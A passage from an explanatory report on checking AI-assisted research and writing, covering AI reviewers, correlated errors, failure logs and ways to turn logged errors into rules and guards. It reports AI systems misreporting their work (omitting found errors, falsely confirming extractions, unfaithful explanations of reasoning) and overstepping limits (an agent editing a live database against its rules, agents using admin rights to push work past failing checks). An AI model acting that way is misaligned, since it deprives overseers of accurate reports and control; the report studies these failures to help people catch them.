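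The instructions also affect detection, at least for some models. When Zubeldia and colleagues replaced a one-sentence request for a referee report with the long instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate in astrophysics rose from 11.9% to 37.3%, while GPT-5.5's hardly changed. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 145 errors planted in 55 papers submitted to ICLR. The models found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when told to compare claims with the results, tables and figures. Giving them the figures as images lowered detection. When the models received only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not been given.

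The lowest detection rate comes from checking extracted data, a task that many researchers would like to hand over to AI. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports a test from autumn 2024 in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked data that a person had copied out of ten sources for a literature review. The model found 2 of 39 deliberate errors. It is now two years old and had to check several documents at once, so current models probably do much better.

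False alarms matter for AI reviewers too. Zubeldia and colleagues report false-positive rates below 10% for most systems on papers without planted errors, though they counted only clear-cut complaints and relied mainly on other models to judge them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that experts found some basic mistakes in AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. One AI reviewer misquoted the authors and then criticised them for the misquotation.

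An AI reviewer can also find an error but fail to report it. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best system reported 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers, and its working log contained some of the errors it left out of its final review.

### Two hundred answers that passed an AI verifier

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) had people check real AI output that an AI verifier had already passed. In December 2025 they gave Aletheia, a Google DeepMind mathematics agent, 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a website listed as open. Aletheia's built-in verifier, which reads proofs written in ordinary language, passed 212 answers as potentially correct.

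Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these, judging 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Most first-round graders were not experts in the problem's field and worked quickly, so a few verdicts may be wrong.

The verifier may have been better than these numbers suggest. Nobody graded the answers to the 488 problems for which none passed. If all of those answers were wrong, the verifier stopped 488 of 625 wrong answers, a hit rate of 78%. Any correct answers among the 488 would lower that rate. In the earlier gate example, a similar hit rate cut the share of wrong claims from 5% to about 1%. Here, nearly everything submitted was wrong, so most of what passed was wrong too. The reliability of a pass depends as much on the quality of the submitted work as on the verifier.

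A formal proof checker such as Lean, which tests every step of a proof mechanically, could have removed most of the flawed answers. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), Joseph Myers notes that formalising the answers could help separate the 137 flawed ones from the 63 correct ones, but would do less to show whether the result was interesting. Most of the 50 answers that were correct but missed the point relied on flawed or misread problem statements. A proof checker would have accepted them, because it only tests the proof against the statement it is given.

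The experts' hardest step was finding out whether someone had already solved the problem. As they searched, the number of new solutions that Aletheia had found on its own fell from nine to four. The other nine of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, which is one reason *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs.

Aletheia did better in February 2026 on FirstProof, a set of ten unpublished research questions. Experts judged six of its answers publishable after minor revisions, although two of the seven experts who assessed one of these answers disagreed. InfoQ (2026) reports that it returned "No solution found" or ran out of time on the other four. Six answers are too few to estimate an error rate, but an agent that declines to answer saves its reviewers a lot of work.

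### When two checks miss the same errors

Two checks in a row are much stronger than one only if they miss different errors. Suppose that one misses 40% of errors and the other 30%. If a and b are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, the share of errors that gets past both is

a·b + ρ·√(a(1 − a)·b(1 − b))

| How the misses overlap | Errors that pass both checks |
|---|---|
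| Independent (ρ = 0) | 12% |
| Correlated (ρ = 0.5) | about 23% |
| The weaker check misses everything the better one misses | 30% |

The better check alone would let 30% through, so in the last case the other check catches nothing new.

In Litvak's results, the eleven systems did not miss errors independently. If they had, the chance of any particular error escaping them all would have been about 1 in 6,500, the product of their miss rates. Seven of the 100 errors escaped them all. Some errors are hard for every model. Combining the systems still helped a great deal, since the best one alone missed 29. But together they produced about 3,600 comments on ten papers, though many presumably repeated one another. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

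Copies of one model may fail in almost all the same cases. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite their own related work, in which two copies of a model worked on the same tasks in sequence. When at least one copy failed, both failed 90% of the time. If two AI reviewers each missed 30% of errors and their misses overlapped that much, about 28% of errors would get past both, compared with 9% if the reviewers were independent. Switching to a different model reduced the overlap, but switching only the vendor did not.

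Mechanical checks can have the same problem, because models increasingly write those too. A model that leaves refunds out of a billing program will probably also leave them out of the tests. If it misreads the brief, the program and the tests will both follow the misreading, and every test will pass. Keeping the tests where the agent can't edit them prevents tampering but not these shared errors. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this separation structural independence, and they stress that it doesn't make the errors statistically independent.

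We don't yet know how much a model's work and its own checks overlap. The 90% figure comes from two copies doing the work, not from one checking the other. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose planting errors written by one model and comparing how many get past checks written by the same model and by a different one, but they have not run the experiment. Until someone does, it seems sensible to have a person choose at least some of the test cases and work out the right answers by hand. A check's standard also shouldn't come from the work it examines, which is another reason to take quoted evidence directly from the source file.

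### What a passed check does to the reviewer

An automated check can also weaken the human gate. In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that announced important events. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it noticed 97%. Both groups had the same information on their gauges, but those with the aid had evidently come to assume that all was well when it announced nothing. People may likewise read a manuscript less carefully once it has passed automated checks, though none of the studies of AI reviewers described here measured how carefully people read afterwards.

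The record of a check can be misleading too. In the study by Stewart-Evans and colleagues, Claude wrongly confirmed that random sentences had been correctly extracted, and in two cases it gave page numbers for them. A reviewer who sees a page number could reasonably assume that Claude had found the sentence on that page.

Even a good AI reviewer makes the human reviewer's job harder, because it removes the easy errors and leaves fewer errors to find. If 5% of claims are wrong and the AI catches 60% of those, only about 2% of the claims the human reviewer reads are wrong. This probably strengthens the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

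Suppose the human reviewer catches 80% of errors when she works alone, so 20% escape. When the AI reviewer checks the work first, 40% of the errors reach her. If she still catches 80% of those, only 8% of the original errors escape. If she catches half, 20% escape, the same as when she works alone. If she catches less than half, the finished work contains more errors than it would have without the AI reviewer.

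The label on a passed check should therefore state exactly what the check tested. "The paper exists, but nobody has checked that it supports this sentence" tells the reviewer what is left to check, while "citation verified" may lead her to move on. To find out whether the labels affect her reading, a team could seed errors that the automated checks are known to miss, show her the check results for only half of the material, and compare the share of seeded errors she catches in each half.

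## What a failure log records and what it leaves out

When a reviewer or an automated check catches an error, most people fix it and move on. Unless somebody also writes down how the error arose and which gates it got past, nobody will remember in a month.

### What goes into an entry

A usable entry has nine fields: the request, the output, the error, the evidence that it is an error, the stage where it entered, the stage where someone caught it, its type, its severity and the change made. The date and model version are worth adding, because a new model may make different mistakes.

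A failure log should copy the request and the output exactly, since small differences in wording can matter. Beyer (2026), in *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification*, gives an example from using Claude Opus 4.6 for legal research on several related lawsuits. When told to consolidate two phases of a filing into one motion, the model immediately merged the documents and produced four new files. When asked whether the phases should be consolidated, it pointed out risks and recommended a hybrid. An entry that said only "asked about consolidation" would not show which wording was used.

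The evidence field keeps false alarms out of the log. It should point to something another person can open, such as the source passage or the story bible entry. Severity is best judged by the harm the error would have done if no one had caught it, not by how long it took to fix, since a wrong dosage takes no longer to correct than a misplaced comma.

The two stage fields show which gates failed. If 30 logged errors were already in a draft when it reached the second gate, and the reviewer there caught 18, that gate's hit rate was at most 60%. It was probably lower, because the log omits errors that nobody found.

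The first entry below follows Beyer's account of a false citation and adds a severity rating. The second uses the island novel from earlier and assumes the model drafted the chapter without seeing the ferry timetable.

| Field | Research error | Creative error |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Find an Iowa case showing that courts weigh several factors when judging unfair business practices | Draft chapter 12, set in November 1987 |
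| Output | A named case with a volume and page number, described as published and affirmed | Nora takes the ferry to the mainland on 9 November |
| Error | No case at that page; the real case was unpublished, and was reversed | No ferries sail in November |
| Evidence | Legal database and the text of the opinion | Story bible, citing chapter 5 |
| Entered | Legal research | Chapter brief, which left out the ferry season |
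| Caught | Manual check, after the model said it had had difficulty | Chapter gate, before approval |
| Type | Invented source details | Contradiction of an established fact |
| Severity | High: a court could have received it | Medium: the ending depends on the ferry |
| Change made | Look up every citation in a database | Trip moved to 27 October; ferry season added to every brief |

The last field should separate corrections to the draft from changes to the working process. In one of Beyer's cases, about water damage, moisture meters had shown 999 at the start. The model began to describe these as final readings after five weeks of drying. Beyer corrected it and the model acknowledged the correction, but it repeated the mistake three sessions later. Correcting the model in chat is a much weaker change than adding a line to a file it reads every time, and anyone who reads the log later needs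 to know which of the two failed.

The log should also record false alarms, such as a query about Nora's intended lie to the policeman, because a hit rate alone can be misleading.

### How entries become categories

After fifty entries, a log is hard to use without categories. People usually create them by writing notes that describe each error in ordinary words, then grouping the notes that seem alike. They then write a definition of what belongs in each group and what doesn't. For the group that includes the ferry error, the definition might be "a statement that conflicts with an approved chapter or the story bible, except where a character is meant to be lying or mistaken".

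The definition needs a test, which is whether two people who apply it separately put the same entries in the same group. Simple percentage agreement flatters them, because two coders who say "no" to most entries will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders go through 50 entries and decide which are contradictions. Both say yes to 10 and both say no to 32, so they agree on 84%. One said yes to 15 entries and the other to 13. Coders who said yes that often at random would agree on 0.30 × 0.26 + 0.70 × 0.74, or about 60%. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.6. The eight disputed entries show where the definition needs work. Someone working alone can code the same entries again after two weeks, without looking at the first attempt, though this won't reveal a misunderstanding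 that persists.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, followed this procedure with systems in which several AI agents share a task. They first wrote open notes on 150 traces, the step-by-step records of runs. They then developed MAST, which sorts 14 types of failure into three groups: faults in how the system was specified, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of the result. After three rounds of coding on a total of 15 traces, the annotators' agreement (kappa) was 0.88. It was 0.79 on systems that had not been used to develop the definitions.

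The kappa of 0.79 is more useful than the 0.88, which comes from a few traces coded by people who were still refining the definitions. It is still high for judgements of this kind. But kappa only measures agreement between coders, who can misread a failure in the same way.

Failure categories also depend on the kind of work they came from. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares MAST with failures among agents that act for different people and keep private information from one another. Three of MAST's types (lost conversation history, conversation resets and repeated steps) don't arise there, because each agent holds its own context. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) builds another taxonomy from 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds. Failures to correct errors and to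 settle disagreements outnumbered isolated first-round mistakes. A log that records only how an error began would miss these failures, so a failed correction should get its own entry. For a novelist who borrows MAST, half of it presumably won't apply, and nothing in it will cover a change in the narrator's voice.

### Twenty-two patterns from one user

Beyer's taxonomy is much closer to what someone experiences when working with a single model for months. Its 22 patterns come from more than 660 hours of legal work in over 80 sessions. Beyer, who had no earlier experience with AI, first corrected errors as they came up, then began naming the ones that recurred. The patterns include Prior Decay, where the model gradually stops following an earlier instruction or correction (the 999 readings are an example), and Completeness Illusion, where it presents five out of eight factors as the full list.

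Beyer's most useful idea here is that "hallucination" is too broad a category to act on. Beyer divides it into six patterns, including filling a gap in knowledge with something plausible, importing an association that doesn't apply, and confirming an earlier answer instead of rechecking it. More source material may help with the first of these but not the last. Beyer also merges types when the user's response would be the same. For example, Prior Decay covers both sudden and gradual forgetting. An engineer would want to separate them, but in either case the user restates the fact and checks the output against the source. This seems a good rule for any private log, since a type that leads to no distinct action is probably not worth coding.

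The taxonomy is weak evidence about how often or why models fail. It is one person's account of one project, and Claude, the model it describes, is credited as having worked on it. Beyer acknowledges much of this and lists agreement between coders as "not yet measured". Beyer also reports no confirmed cases of five predicted links, in which one type of error would set off another.

A second coder would have quickly run into problems with the labels. The list of patterns uses T for repeating the same error across sessions, while the worked examples use it for Retrospective Coherence Bias, the habit of defending a mistake after the fact. Beyer counts this bias among the 22, but the list has no row for it. K and R also have two names each. These clashes probably arose as the scheme grew, and any log that runs for months will produce some. Keeping the definitions in one dated file, and recoding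 old entries when a definition changes, would prevent most of them.

### Why the model's explanation is weak evidence

Beyer also assigns each pattern a type of cause, such as a "training artifact" or a limit of the model's architecture. A user can't observe these causes. Beyer often asked the model what kind of mistake it had made, which is natural but an unreliable way to fill in a log.

In the same project, the model saved some updates in the wrong folder. When Beyer pointed this out, the model argued that the location was appropriate because the file existed there, the content suited it and the save had worked. The argument was coherent, and only knowing the right folder kept Beyer from accepting it. Beyer's remedy is to go back to the moment of the decision and ask whether the model had checked which folder was correct, which in this case it had not. This question works because anyone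 can check the answer in the session record without relying on the model's account of its reasons.

Controlled experiments have found the same weakness. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions arranged so that the right answer was always option A. On new questions, the models often chose A when it was wrong and gave reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. That year Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut short a model's written reasoning or inserted mistakes into it. On some tasks the final answer seldom changed, so the written steps can't have had much influence on it. In 2025 another Anthropic team, led by Yanda Chen, put hints in questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged doing so only about a quarter of the time.

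Those models are old, and newer ones may disclose more. But the experiments tested reasoning that the models wrote before answering, whereas someone filling in a log asks for an explanation afterwards. By then the model has at best a transcript to interpret, so there is less reason to trust its explanation.

Beyer also argues that researchers overlook the problem because their standard method is to ask an AI what went wrong. That doesn't fit the experiments by Turpin's and Lanham's teams, who changed the question or the reasoning and checked how the answer was affected, without relying on the model's account of itself. Beyer adds that the problem may be a permanent feature of how models generate text, but offers no test of this claim.

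The same approach works on a small scale. If the author suspects that the model put Nora on a November ferry because the brief left out the sailing season, she can have it draft the scene ten times with the season in the brief and ten times without. If the ferry appears in six of the drafts written without the season and in none of the others, she has good evidence that the omission caused the error. Until someone runs a test like this, the entry should label the cause a guess.

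Asking a different model doesn't settle the matter either. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, had three additional models judge runs from the final response and the correct answer. The models could disagree about the type of failure even with the same inputs and definitions. They also had less information than a person with the full record, which is another reason to keep the request and the intermediate steps.

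### Estimating the errors nobody found

The largest gap in a failure log is the errors that nobody caught. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a review which found that software inspections catch 57% of defects on average. If manuscripts are similar, a log kept after one inspection would omit an average of 43% of the errors.

Software engineers estimate how much is missing with a method borrowed from biologists. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist marks one catch, puts the fish back and makes a second catch. If 60% of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 60% of the fish in the lake. In a software inspection, the defects found by two reviewers take the place of the two catches.

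Suppose that one reviewer, Ana, finds 12 errors in a draft, and another, Ben, finds 10. Six are the same.

| | Ben found it | Ben missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana found it | 6 | 6 |
| Ana missed it | 4 | 4 (estimated) |

Ana found six of Ben's ten, so her hit rate seems to be 60%. If her 12 errors are 60% of the total, the total is 20. In general,

N = n₁ · n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each reviewer found and m is the number they share. Between them they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 errors, so about four remain.

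With counts this small, the estimate is rough. Douglas Chapman's correction, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, gives 19.4 and also works when the reviewers found no errors in common. An approximate 95% interval reaches about 25, so zero to nine errors could remain. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, recommend reporting an interval for this reason.

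The simple formula rests on four assumptions:

- Both reviewers read the same version, and nobody fixes or adds errors in between.
- They work separately and don't see each other's notes.
- Every error is as easy to find as every other, although one reviewer may be better than the other.
- Every item counted is a real error, and someone has matched entries that describe the same one.

Matching the lists takes some care, because one error can show up in several places and two people may describe it differently. For this reason, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) had two people merge the inspectors' lists in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. If Ana and Ben talk while they work, they will find more of the same errors and the estimate will be too low. It will be too high if Ana checks only numbers and Ben only quotations, because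 their lists will have few errors in common.

Shared blind spots do the most damage. If the draft had ten more errors that neither Ana nor Ben knew enough statistics to catch, the true total would be 30. Their lists would stay the same, so the formula would still give 20. They would believe four errors remained when there were 14.

This can happen even when none of the errors are invisible. In one setting that El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated, two equally able inspectors check a document with 30 defects. Each inspector has a 72% chance of finding any of the ten easy defects and an 8% chance of finding any of the twenty hard ones. On average, each finds 8.8 defects, 5.3 of them in common, and together they find 12.3. The formula gives a total of about 14.6, which suggests that two or three defects remain, when nearly eighteen do. The estimate is too low because the defects that both inspectors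 find are almost all easy ones.

Briand and colleagues also found that estimates tended to be too low when they tested them on inspections of NASA requirements documents whose actual defects they knew. With fewer than four inspectors, no method was accurate enough. They recommend a more complex formula that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also attribute low estimates to unmet assumptions. But *Evaluation of capture recapture models*, which used naturally occurring defects from student projects, found that estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second.

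El-Emam and Laitenberger are more optimistic about two inspectors because they ask only whether the estimate leads to the right decision. Suppose the inspectors find 20 of 30 defects and the estimated total is 24, which is 20% too low. A team that requires inspections to catch at least 57% of defects would still be right to pass the document, because the inspectors caught an estimated 83% and an actual 67%. Across 48 simulated settings, Chapman's formula led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting again. In the setting with twenty hard defects, however, the team would estimate that it had caught 84% of the defects and pass the document, when it had caught only 41%.

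For a research or writing project with two reviewers, a high estimate is a good reason to check again, but a low one is poor evidence that the draft is clean. The choice of reviewers matters more than the formula. Two copies of one AI model are a bad pair because they tend to fail on the same items. A person and an AI reviewer are probably better, as long as the person finishes before seeing the AI's list and somebody removes the AI's false alarms before counting.

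Seeded errors can replace the second reviewer, as Harlan Mills proposed for software in 1972. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 seeded errors and 21 real ones, the draft originally had an estimated 30 real errors. Briand and colleagues cite the objection that seeded defects are much easier to find than natural ones. If so, this estimate is also too low.

### Blame and the entries nobody writes

Some errors may never reach the log even though somebody caught them. Beyer recorded errors only when they were disruptive enough to stop work, usually in bursts after several had piled up, and did not record small mistakes that took seconds to fix. The log therefore over-represents severe and clustered errors and under-represents the routine ones that a reviewer corrects without thinking.

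People in a team also have reasons to keep quiet about failures. Aviation dealt with this problem in the 1970s, after an airliner bound for Washington hit a mountain in 1974. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* describes how a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain earlier. That airline warned its own pilots, but other airlines never heard about the near miss.

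The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. According to the pilots' association AOPA, it received no reports in six months. The airline pilots' union said the FAA could not be the recipient because it could also punish whoever sent the reports. NASA, which had no power over pilots' licences, took over that role, and the FAA offered immunity as an incentive. This became the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA describes as voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, with limited immunity for those who report. It has received more than two million reports, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* page. Several things changed at once, so we can't tell from this history whether confidentiality, immunity or the new recipient mattered most.

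In AI-assisted work, the person best placed to log an error that got past a verification gate is often the reviewer who approved the work. If a supervisor reads the log before deciding on promotions, that reviewer has a good reason to fix the error without logging it. The reviewer's name belongs in the gate's record, but the log entry only has to identify the gate. In a team of three, everyone will know who it was anyway, so how the supervisor responds to the first few entries will probably matter more than any rule about names.

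Voluntary reports are also a poor measure of how often things go wrong. If entries double in a month, the model may have become worse, or people may have become more willing to write errors down. A team that wants an error rate should check every item in a random sample of the output and count the errors. Comparing the model's drafts with the final versions would also show how many corrections were never logged.

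*Motivations for Incident Reporting* raises a further objection: many reports only remind operators of hazards they already understand but find difficult to avoid, and the money might do more good if it were spent on safety improvements. Keeping a failure log can also take a lot of time. Once a type of error has a clear definition and a few full entries, a tally mark with the date and stage is enough for each ordinary case. Full entries can then be kept for errors that are severe, new, or recur after a change meant to prevent them.

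## How logged failures are used to change the model's output

Logging an error does not change the model, which starts each session with no memory of the last one unless the software supplies it. Somebody has to turn the log entry into something that affects later work, and there are five main ways to do this. Suppose, for example, that a model listed a real paper under the wrong authors, and a reviewer caught and logged the mistake.

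### Five routes from a log entry to different output

**A standing instruction** needs only the log entry and a file that the software loads at the start of every session. The user rewrites the error as a rule, such as "copy authors' names from the paper's first page", and adds it to the file. The rule is then in the model's context, the text it works from, even when nobody asks for a reference. Coding agents read such rules from files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes these files as a long-term memory that saves developers from explaining the same rules in every session. Chat programs often have a settings box for such rules.

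**Retrieval** adds the entry to the prompt only when it seems relevant to the new request. Software turns the new request and every logged request into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then adds the log entries whose requests match most closely. A request to format a bibliography would bring up the entry about wrong authors, but a request to draw a graph would not. Someone without this software can search the log for a keyword and paste in the relevant lessons.

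**Automatic rewriting** has a model improve the instructions by trial and error. It needs a set of examples that a program can score, such as fifty papers whose authors somebody has confirmed. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that works roughly like this:

1. Run the current instructions on a few examples, and record the scores and any comments on what went wrong.
2. Give a model the instructions, the record of the work and the comments, and ask for better instructions.
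3. Run the new instructions on the same examples, and discard them unless the score improves.
4. Score the new version on a separate set of examples. Pick the next version to revise from those that do best on at least one example.
5. When the budget runs out, keep the version with the best average.

The comments can include human-written explanations, so a failure log could supply them. Most people who write standing instructions skip the third step, so they never find out whether a rule they added made any difference.

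**Further training** changes the model's weights. In the training method that Agrawal and colleagues compared with GEPA, the model attempts each task several times, a program scores the attempts, and the weights are adjusted to make the better attempts more likely. The method used 24,000 attempts for each type of task, so a log of fifty errors would be far too small.

**A mechanical check** works only for errors that a program can recognise. The user writes a test, confirms that the logged output fails it and the corrected version passes, and sets it to run on all new work. In the example, a script would look up each title in a database, compare the listed authors with those in the draft, and block the draft if they differ. The model may keep making the mistake just as often, but the draft can't move on until someone corrects it.

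An ordinary user can write standing instructions and search a log by hand. Mechanical checks take some programming, though a model can write the script and the user can test it on the logged error. GEPA's code is public, but using it takes programming skill and a set of scored examples. Further training is mostly for companies and research groups.

### What the experiments found

In 2022 Aman Madaan and colleagues built MemPrompt, an early version of retrieval that stored users' explanations of what GPT-3 had misunderstood. If GPT-3 took "similar to" to mean "sounds like", the user explained that it meant "has a similar meaning", and the system added this explanation to later requests of the same kind. A year later Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced Reflexion, in which the model writes its own lesson after a failed attempt and uses it in the next one. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine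 Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) points out that such methods build their context for a single interaction, so lessons don't accumulate.

Several systems from 2025 do carry lessons over to new tasks. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), a model updated a page of notes as it worked through a series of problems, without being told whether its answers were right. One task was the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four given numbers. GPT-4o's score rose from 10% to 99% because early on it came up with a short program to try every combination and saved it in its notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without a program and improved only from 12% to 14%. GPT-4o's gain came from saving a success, which a failure log wouldn't have recorded.

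Some of the other gains came from better instructions rather than the notes. On 133 problems from an American school mathematics competition, Claude scored 6.7% originally, 30.1% with the new instructions and an empty page of notes, and 40.6% with both the instructions and the notes. GPT-4o scored 24.1% with an empty page and 24.8% with notes.

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, used retrieval with agents that carried out tasks on websites, such as a shop and a forum. After each task, the model judged whether it had succeeded and wrote up to three lessons. One task was to find the date of a customer's first purchase. An agent without these lessons looked only at the recent orders, while an agent with a relevant lesson opened the full order history and found the right date.

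This study also tested how much the failures contributed. On 187 shopping tasks, the success rate was 39.0% with no lessons, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone, and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. Adding the lessons from failures therefore led to about six more successful tasks, a difference that could be due to chance.

Agentic Context Engineering, or ACE, stores each lesson as a separate item with a count of how often it has helped or misled the model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed it this way after seeing a model that rewrote all its notes after every task lose most of them in a single step. The notes shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model had scored without notes. In ACE, ordinary code adds new items and removes duplicates, so the model never rewrites the whole list. Keeping a copy of a long instruction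 file before asking a model to tidy it up makes it possible to recover anything the model drops.

The table gives the main result for each system, with two results for ACE on a task that involves labelling terms in financial reports.

| System | Task and model | Before | After | Source of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Game of 24, GPT-4o | 10% | 99% | Model's own judgement |
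| GEPA | Average of six tasks, GPT-4.1 Mini | 53.0 | 65.2 | Scored training examples |
| ReasoningBank | 684 website tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% | Model's own judgement |
| ACE | Tasks in simulated apps, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4% | 57.2% | Whether the code ran |
| ACE | Financial labels, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.7% | 76.7% | Correct answers |
| ACE | Financial labels, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.7% | 67.3% | Model's own judgement |

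The last two rows are probably the most useful for anyone who keeps a failure log. ACE's lessons made the model better at labelling when the correct answers were supplied, but worse when they weren't. In the simulated apps, the agent wrote code, so a failed command showed that something was wrong even without the correct answer, whereas a wrong label in a financial report doesn't produce an error message. ACE did gain 11 points without answers on a second financial task, which involved calculations, so the loss isn't inevitable. Still, lessons are safer when they rest on evidence from outside the model, and a well-kept log has such evidence in every entry.

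Rewriting instructions can also improve results more than further training does. For Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA raised the six-task average from 45.2 to 54.9, while further training raised it to 48.9 with about six times as many attempts. Training did better on competition mathematics (38% against 32%). The instructions GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by nine points, so good instructions written for one model can also help another.

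In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), a model improves the procedure for writing the notes as well as the notes themselves. The paper reports higher training accuracy than ACE from about a fifth as many attempts, but training accuracy doesn't show how well the notes work on new tasks.

Most of these experiments used models that are a year or two old. Newer models make fewer of the mistakes that the notes corrected, so the gains would probably be smaller today.

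### When written rules fail

The evidence that standing instructions help is weak. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 software projects whose developers had written an instruction file. With the file, the agents solved 2.4 percentage points more tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). When the agents wrote the file themselves, they solved 2 percentage points fewer (p = 0.37). These files also raised costs by about a fifth.

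The agents did follow the instructions. When a file mentioned a software tool called uv, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, and otherwise almost never. They also ran more tests and read more files, but didn't solve many more problems. Eight of the 12 files written by developers included an overview of the project, but these didn't help the agents find the relevant code sooner.

This result gives little reason to expect a long instruction file to make a model more capable. It is weaker evidence about rules that came from a failure log, because the study measured whether agents solved the task, not whether they repeated an old mistake. A rule telling the agent to use uv may help a project that requires it without affecting the score. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the file to instructions the agent couldn't find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions, and many logged errors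 lead to rules of that kind.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared loading the whole file at the start with pointing agents to relevant pages. Jarmak lists both studies under null or conflicting results.

Agents also break written rules. In *The Feature That Has Never Worked*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes 64 incidents from a live-music app he was building with AI agents. In 19 of them, the agent broke a rule it already had. The most common failure was shipping work without testing it, which happened in 31 incidents. An incident could count in both categories.

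In one case, the app still listed a concert as scheduled after it had begun, and Meiklejohn told the agent that the show was happening right now. The agent changed the live database directly, although its stored rules required every change to go through a migration, a script that records what changed. The direct edit also removed the only chance to see whether the repaired code would have worked that night. The agent later explained that it had put urgency first. Meiklejohn saw similar behaviour in other incidents and suspects that agents skip procedures when a request sounds urgent. He may be right, but sending the same request with and without the urgent wording would provide better evidence than the agent's own explanation.

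The 19 incidents don't show how often agents disobey, because the incident database leaves out the times they followed the same rules. The incidents also don't really contradict Gloaguen and colleagues. A rule about which tool to use rarely interferes with the task, whereas the database rule prohibited the quickest way to do what the user wanted.

When Meiklejohn asked the agent to prevent another error from recurring, it recorded a promise to check its queries against real data. He objected, and it added a rule to its instruction file. He now accepts only fixes that run as code. One is a hook, a script that runs automatically before the agent acts and blocks direct changes to the database. Another stops the build if anyone restores a faulty condition that made the app skip concerts.

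By April 2026 he had 56 of these guards. He says they are the only measures that have reduced incidents and that some types of incident have become rarer, but he doesn't give before-and-after rates. This is one developer's judgement about his own project, but it makes sense because a hook works whether or not the model follows its instructions.

Mechanical guards also have limits. In some of his incidents, agents used administrator rights to push work through while automated checks were failing, so a check is reliable only if the agent can't override it. The feature that switches concerts to "live" also broke seven times in thirteen days, with causes including missing time-zone data, mismatched data types and duplicate concerts, and a guard against any one of these would not have caught the others.

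### How stored lessons go wrong

A correct lesson can still do harm by crowding the context. According to *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), a model attends well to only a limited amount of context, so every rule takes some attention away from the task. In the shopping tests by Ouyang and colleagues, agents succeeded 49.7% of the time with lessons from the most similar past task, 46.0% with lessons from two tasks and 44.4% with lessons from four. Agents completed about ten more test tasks with lessons from one past task than with lessons from four, so part of the difference may be chance.

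Agrawal and colleagues found a much more extreme case by running GEPA in reverse to search for harmful instructions. Adding irrelevant facts, such as that honey never spoils, cut GPT-5 Mini's score on competition problems from 76% to 10%. The model usually ended its response with the placeholder from its formatting instructions instead of an answer. Irrelevant sentences can therefore do harm, though ordinary rules won't do nearly this much, because the search selected for the worst wording it could find.

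Relevance probably matters more than length. Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect of length among instruction files, though the developers' files averaged only 641 words. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* produced notes of 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. It seems sensible to limit the standing file to rules that apply to nearly every session and retrieve the rest when a task needs them.

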